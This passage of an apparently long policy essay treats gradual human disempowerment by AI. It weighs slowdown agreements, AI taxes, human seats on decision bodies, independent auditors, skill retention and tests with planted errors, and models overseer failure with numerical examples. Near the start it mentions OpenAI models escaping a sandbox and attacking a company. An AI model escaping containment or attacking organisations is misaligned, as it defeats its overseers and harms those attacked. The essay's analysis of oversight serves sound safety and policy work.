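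But shocks don't always make overseers more careful. The Bulgarian fraud scandal pushed Dutch officials to treat innocent parents more harshly. A cyberattack might similarly convince governments that people react too slowly, and lead them to hand more of their defences to AI. A shock helps only if it makes people want more oversight and enough of them still know how to provide it.

### Whether a slow decline would cause a shock

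OpenAI's models did things that a journalist could describe in a sentence, such as escaping from a sandbox or attacking a company. Gradual disempowerment might not produce such clear incidents, because no single day has to be much worse than the one before.

Some events could still expose gradual disempowerment. If a widely used AI service broke down for a week, hospitals and tax offices might discover that nobody remembered how to work without it. Mass layoffs could also provoke a response, but only where companies dismissed people quickly. A company that stopped replacing staff who retired might lose as many workers without any news coverage.

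Jedlička suggests that people may not need a disaster to prompt them to act. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of an AI breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough happens. An expectation can fulfill itself, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A widespread belief that AI would soon leave people powerless could instead lead them to prevent that.

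Calls for pacing in 2026 fit this idea loosely, since many people worried about future systems as well as recent incidents. Jedlička doesn't claim to know when such a change would come or whether it would succeed. He notes that societies may follow something like the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was meant to remove. An uprising would be more likely to fail if the government had already automated its security forces.

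### Whether caution survives renewed competition

A shock also has to produce lasting changes that remain once people stop worrying about it. Two recent analyses suggest that the usual argument against slowing down, that China would catch up, describes a smaller danger than many people think. Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow its research because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not its research lead of a few months.

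ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

If these estimates are roughly right, a leader that holds back also slows its followers, so it loses less to competitors than the earlier examples of shrinking market shares suggest. But the estimates concern AI research, and a bank that keeps its human loan officers doesn't slow its rivals at all.

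Voluntary restraint also has to hold whenever a new rival appears or quarterly results disappoint, and AI developers have already given themselves ways out of several safety commitments. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research on more capable AI from January 2027 could provide about a year of extra time, which they think is probably too little unless governments use it to create more durable rules. Amodei similarly argued that only a law, rather than voluntary measures, could make sure everyone complied.

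Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. An extension while OpenAI and Google were releasing better models would be good evidence that a company can keep its safeguards under pressure. If training resumes in January, we won't learn much, because the safeguards may really be ready by then.

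## Choosing measures that make joint failure less likely

A measure can make joint failure less likely by weakening a pressure that all overseers share, as an agreement among rivals to slow down would. It can also help each overseer withstand that pressure. For example, a law could require insurers to keep skilled claims staff. Or it can add overseers that the pressure barely affects, such as a newspaper with a guaranteed income and its own sources.

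Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals differently. They want to measure how much influence people have lost, limit the influence of AI, strengthen the influence of people, and work out how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps".

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion. In its speculative model, institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Formal ways to contest decisions, and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, delay the loss until 25 to 35 years. They don't prevent it, because they only work if institutions still have the capacity they are losing. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but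 even if they are right, ten extra years would be valuable if people used them to build more durable safeguards.

### Three measures for ten overseers

The country in the earlier example has ten overseers and a 25% chance of high pressure. Each overseer has a 90% chance of failing under high pressure and a 10% chance otherwise. The government can adopt only one of three measures. It could join an agreement that halves the chance of high pressure. It could make one overseer independent, so that it fails 30% of the time whatever the pressure. Or it could strengthen all ten, so that each fails 80% of the time under high pressure instead of 90%.

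| Measure | At least 5 fail | At least 8 fail | All 10 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.2% | 8.7% |
| Halve the chance of high pressure | 12.6% | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| Make one overseer independent | 25.2% | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Strengthen all ten | 25.0% | 16.9% | 2.7% |

If catastrophe requires all ten failures, the agreement is the worst of the three measures. If eight are enough, it is clearly the best, and the independent overseer helps only a little. If five are enough, only the agreement helps much. Making one overseer independent would raise the chance of at least one failure from 74% to 80%, because its failures would no longer be correlated with the other overseers'.

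Independent overseers are more useful in groups. With a threshold of eight, one cuts the risk from 23.2% to 20.7%, a second cuts it to 16%, and a third cuts it to 10%. The third helps more than the first because three working overseers are enough to prevent eight failures. A government that paid for only one might wrongly conclude that independence wasn't worth the money.

Adopting all three measures would reduce the chance of at least eight failures to 6.6% and the chance of ten to 0.5%.

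The table doesn't show how hard each measure would be to carry out. Halving the chance of high pressure is probably the hardest, since rivals would have to agree to it. But if the catastrophe can happen once enough safeguards fail, rather than only when all of them do, it is also the measure most worth pursuing.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement weakens competitive pressure only if each rival expects the others to keep it. In the United States, it may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed their paying subscribers. The legal question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether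 such coordination needs special legal protection.

Officials seem doubtful that cooperation on AI safety needs an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use it to keep out newcomers. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

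Ferguson's worry is reasonable, and a law could partly address it by binding both newcomers and established companies. A law would also suit the problem better than a private agreement, because gradual disempowerment depends on the banks, insurers and ministries that use AI as well as the companies that develop it. Thousands of users can't easily negotiate an agreement, but a legislature could require every insurer to keep some human review.

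Countries have no legislature above them, so they have to rely on each other's promises. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

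These talks are a useful start, but with an unwritten promise, each side has little to check. An officer who approves a target after a five-second look still counts as "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

### Taxing AI

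Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, which could pay for redistribution and for human participation in important sectors. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on AI companies' revenue and one on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A revenue tax would apply even to companies that make no profit, which Ramzanali says still include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

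A tax on AI at ordinary rates would hardly change the incentive to delegate. The insurer in the earlier example paid $0.10 per claim for AI and $2 for a human reviewer. A 10% tax would raise the cost of AI to $0.11, and only a 1,900% tax would make the two cost the same.

The extra cent could still do some good if it paid for human review. It would cover one claim in 200, or 5,000 a year at an insurer that handled a million. Reviewing that many claims would be enough to reveal many kinds of error and keep several people in practice.

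How a government spends the money may therefore matter more than how it collects it. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* compares two American bills. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would distribute money directly to Americans or in some other way that Congress chose. Representative Greg Casar's bill would support people affected by AI, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that it would fund work including housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar's approach seems better at preserving influence, because carers can strike, unlike people who only receive a payment. But carers don't check AI systems, so to help with oversight directly, some of the money would have to go to reviewers, inspectors or reporters.

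ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), a think tank commentary, objects that taxes on tokens, computing or automation make companies pay simply for using AI. It also questions whether governments will run short of money. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in one year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's level. For the tax base to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to roughly 21%.

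These figures are reassuring about budgets but are weak evidence about workers' influence. According to Ramzanali, about three quarters of US federal tax revenue now comes from taxes on labour. If that share fell, workers could lose much of their leverage even while total revenue grew, as in the earlier example of redistribution.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that companies use as productive capital. A tax on only the consumer services would raise money from chatbot subscriptions without discouraging investment, but it also wouldn't discourage the insurer from automating its claims. The tax would also be hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, one expert asks how anyone could identify a single token when digital things can multiply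 and divide endlessly.

Governments could tax data centres, which are relatively easy to find. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill would tax their gross receipts. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures. Such a tax could therefore be popular, but a government that came to depend on it would lose money whenever it restrained AI. Spending the proceeds on temporary projects, such as training, would create less dependence than spending them on pensions.

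### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in groups that make high-stakes decisions in fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum should reflect what makes a decision legitimate and reversible in each field.

Their model of coalitions helps show what a given minimum number of human seats would achieve. In the five-seat hiring committee, if people keep three seats, the two AI systems need only one person's support to form a majority. If people keep four seats, every majority includes at least two people. Neither rule would stop an AI system from choosing the shortlist, so a separate rule might let committee members add candidates the system had rejected.

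The employee who approved 2,000 claims a day would also satisfy a law that required only a human decision on every claim. A better law might require an insurer's reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors and let the insurer decide how many reviewers it needs.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A rule requiring human review of every claim would cost the insurer $2 per claim, while one requiring careful review of a random 5% would cost $0.10 per claim on average. Sampling wouldn't help most customers whose claims the system wrongly rejected, but it would give insurers much less reason to evade the rule, and some people would still understand the work.

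Kulveit and colleagues also propose limiting AI systems' ownership of assets and requiring their output to be clear enough that people can still navigate law, science and government on their own. Clear output would make review quicker, though reviewers might trust a clear explanation too easily.

### Overseers with different weaknesses

A regulator could forbid auditors from using the same AI model as the companies they audit. But the experiments on shared errors suggest that a weaker model, or staff who read a random sample of the original records, might add more protection than a second leading model.

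Using a different AI model also doesn't help an overseer that loses its budget. An overseer counts as independent in the ten-overseer example only if high pressure doesn't make it more likely to fail. That probably requires its own money and information as well as its own software. A public body with a ten-year budget and the right to inspect original documents might come close.

Some of these overseers could come from outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that businesses and civil society groups can sometimes compensate for gaps in government action. A union, an insurer and a charity answer to different people, so they are less likely to give in for the same reason, unless they all depend on donations or contracts from AI companies.

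Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. More auditors are welcome, but the companies will be hiring their own overseers, as banks did when they hired the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. If all six chose the same audit firm, they would add closer to one overseer than six. The auditors will monitor the safety of models, not how much other institutions have delegated to those models.

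Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. A tenant's delegate might read every rule a housing office publishes and contest a bad decision within minutes. Like AI advisers, though, delegates running on the same model would share its blind spots.

### Keeping people who could take over

Skilled people make an overseer harder to deceive and quicker to repair. In the earlier example, where overseers work for ten years on average and take ten years to recover, the chance that at least eight are out of action at any given time is 5.5%. Cutting the recovery time to five years reduces that chance to 0.3%. Doubling the average time before they fail would have the same effect, so a government could choose whichever was cheaper.

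Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation they would need to do so. This leaves open how much human work is enough to maintain that expertise.

Practice may be more useful if a few people do most of it. An office of 100 people that leaves 5% of its work to humans could have everyone do 5% of their tasks unaided, or have five specialists do all of their tasks unaided. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill, with the same illustrative values as before, sharing the practice would leave everyone with a skill of about 0.03 out of 1, while five specialists could keep full skill. If each skilled person could train one more per year, the five could grow to 100 in a little over four years.

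Although the model is untested and all five specialists could leave, it is still a good reason not to spread practice among too many people. Specialists also need work that they find worthwhile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends research on how to use the thinking that people still do better than AI. An army could probably keep good analysts more easily by giving them that work than by paying them to rehearse for an emergency.

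### Coordination without a single point of failure

An agreement to reduce competitive pressure needs someone to check that everyone keeps it. If a central authority does all the checking, the parties to the agreement may dismiss their own inspectors to save money, and the authority could then become a single point of failure.

Suppose the agreement that halves the chance of high pressure creates such an authority, and there is a 20% chance that the authority fails and disables all ten overseers. The chance of at least eight failures would then be 29%, compared with 23% without an agreement. The agreement would reduce the risk only if that 20% chance were instead below about 13%. If catastrophe required all ten failures, the limit would be about 5%.

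If the overseers keep their own staff and can refuse what the authority approves, the authority's failure doesn't automatically make them all fail. They lose the benefit of the agreement and face the original pressure again. With the same 20% chance that the authority fails, the chance of at least eight failures is now 14%.

The authority should therefore set minimum standards that members can exceed, and members should keep the ability to inspect each other. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than a single inspectorate, and members could use their inspectors to spy on or harass rivals. But it keeps much of the protection against competition without requiring everyone to trust one institution.

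Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people need institutions that preserve meaningful human agency, and that building these requires enough stability among competing powers. They call the two prerequisites interdependent. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for a complete international system before protecting courts and regulators at home.

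### What is worth doing alone

A company or country that limits AI on its own bears all the disadvantages of doing so, and its rivals may gain. Kulveit and colleagues say that the success of such limits depends on international coordination, and that they will be much less effective if few countries adopt them.

Some measures are worth adopting even if no one else adopts them. An auditor that uses a different model from its client may catch more fraud, and a hospital whose staff can work without its software will cope better with a cyberattack. Competition is less likely to force organizations to drop these measures, because they also benefit whoever pays for them. A country can also apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, so that domestic companies don't lose customers at home to less regulated rivals, though this doesn't protect their exports.

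For more expensive measures, a country could pass a law that takes effect only when enough others pass similar ones. The Paris Agreement on climate change worked this way, coming into force only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of greenhouse-gas emissions, had joined. No country has to take on the full expense before others do, although each may still wait for the others to sign. Under such a law, a country would add safeguards because others had, unlike a company that promises to drop its safeguards if a rival does.

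### Testing whether a measure works

Adoption figures can't show whether a measure works, because people may gain influence through some uses of AI and lose it through others. The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining these figures with other evidence, such as interviews with users.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking their three coalition metrics over years. They also want new AI systems tested for their effects on human decision-making, alongside the existing tests of safety and abilities. Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use whenever a new model comes out.

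These metrics would show whether AI systems had taken seats on a committee. They could miss human reviewers who approve everything, since every member of the committee would still be human. Override rates, review times and unaided work would help detect such reviewers, and planted errors would test for them directly.

If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so a five-point drop on the next test would be weak evidence that they had become worse. The errors should include subtle ones, and reviewers shouldn't know when to expect them. Whoever plants them shouldn't rely on the AI system under test to invent them, because it may be unable to generate the kinds of errors it fails to detect.

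A drill in which people take the work back can reveal obstacles other than a lack of skill. Staff might know how to assess claims but find that the records are in a format only the software can read, or that the supplier's contract prevents them from changing a decision. A drill should therefore include reversing some real decisions as well as making new ones. One day without the system may be enough to find missing passwords, but it could take a month to find out whether the staff can keep up. A hospital that can't safely stop using its system could start with a single ward or use past cases.

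The standard for comparison should stay fixed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss against what they could have achieved without the AI, judged by the goals they had at the start. An office could likewise compare the results of every drill with the office's performance before automation. If it handled 10% fewer cases by hand each year and compared itself only with the year before, no single result would look alarming, but after ten years it could handle only about 35% as many as at the start.

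Institutions should also test their overseers during periods of high pressure, because nearly all the risk in the ten-overseer example comes from those periods. An insurer should test its reviewers after a storm has doubled their workload, and a regulator should test its inspectors after a budget cut.

Good results after a measure is introduced don't prove that the measure caused them. A government could require human review in half of its benefit offices, chosen at random, and in the rest two years later. If catch rates and drill results stayed higher in the offices that started first, that would be good evidence that the rule worked. The government would still need to repeat the comparison as AI improved, since a rule that helps when the software makes frequent mistakes may become a formality when mistakes are rare.
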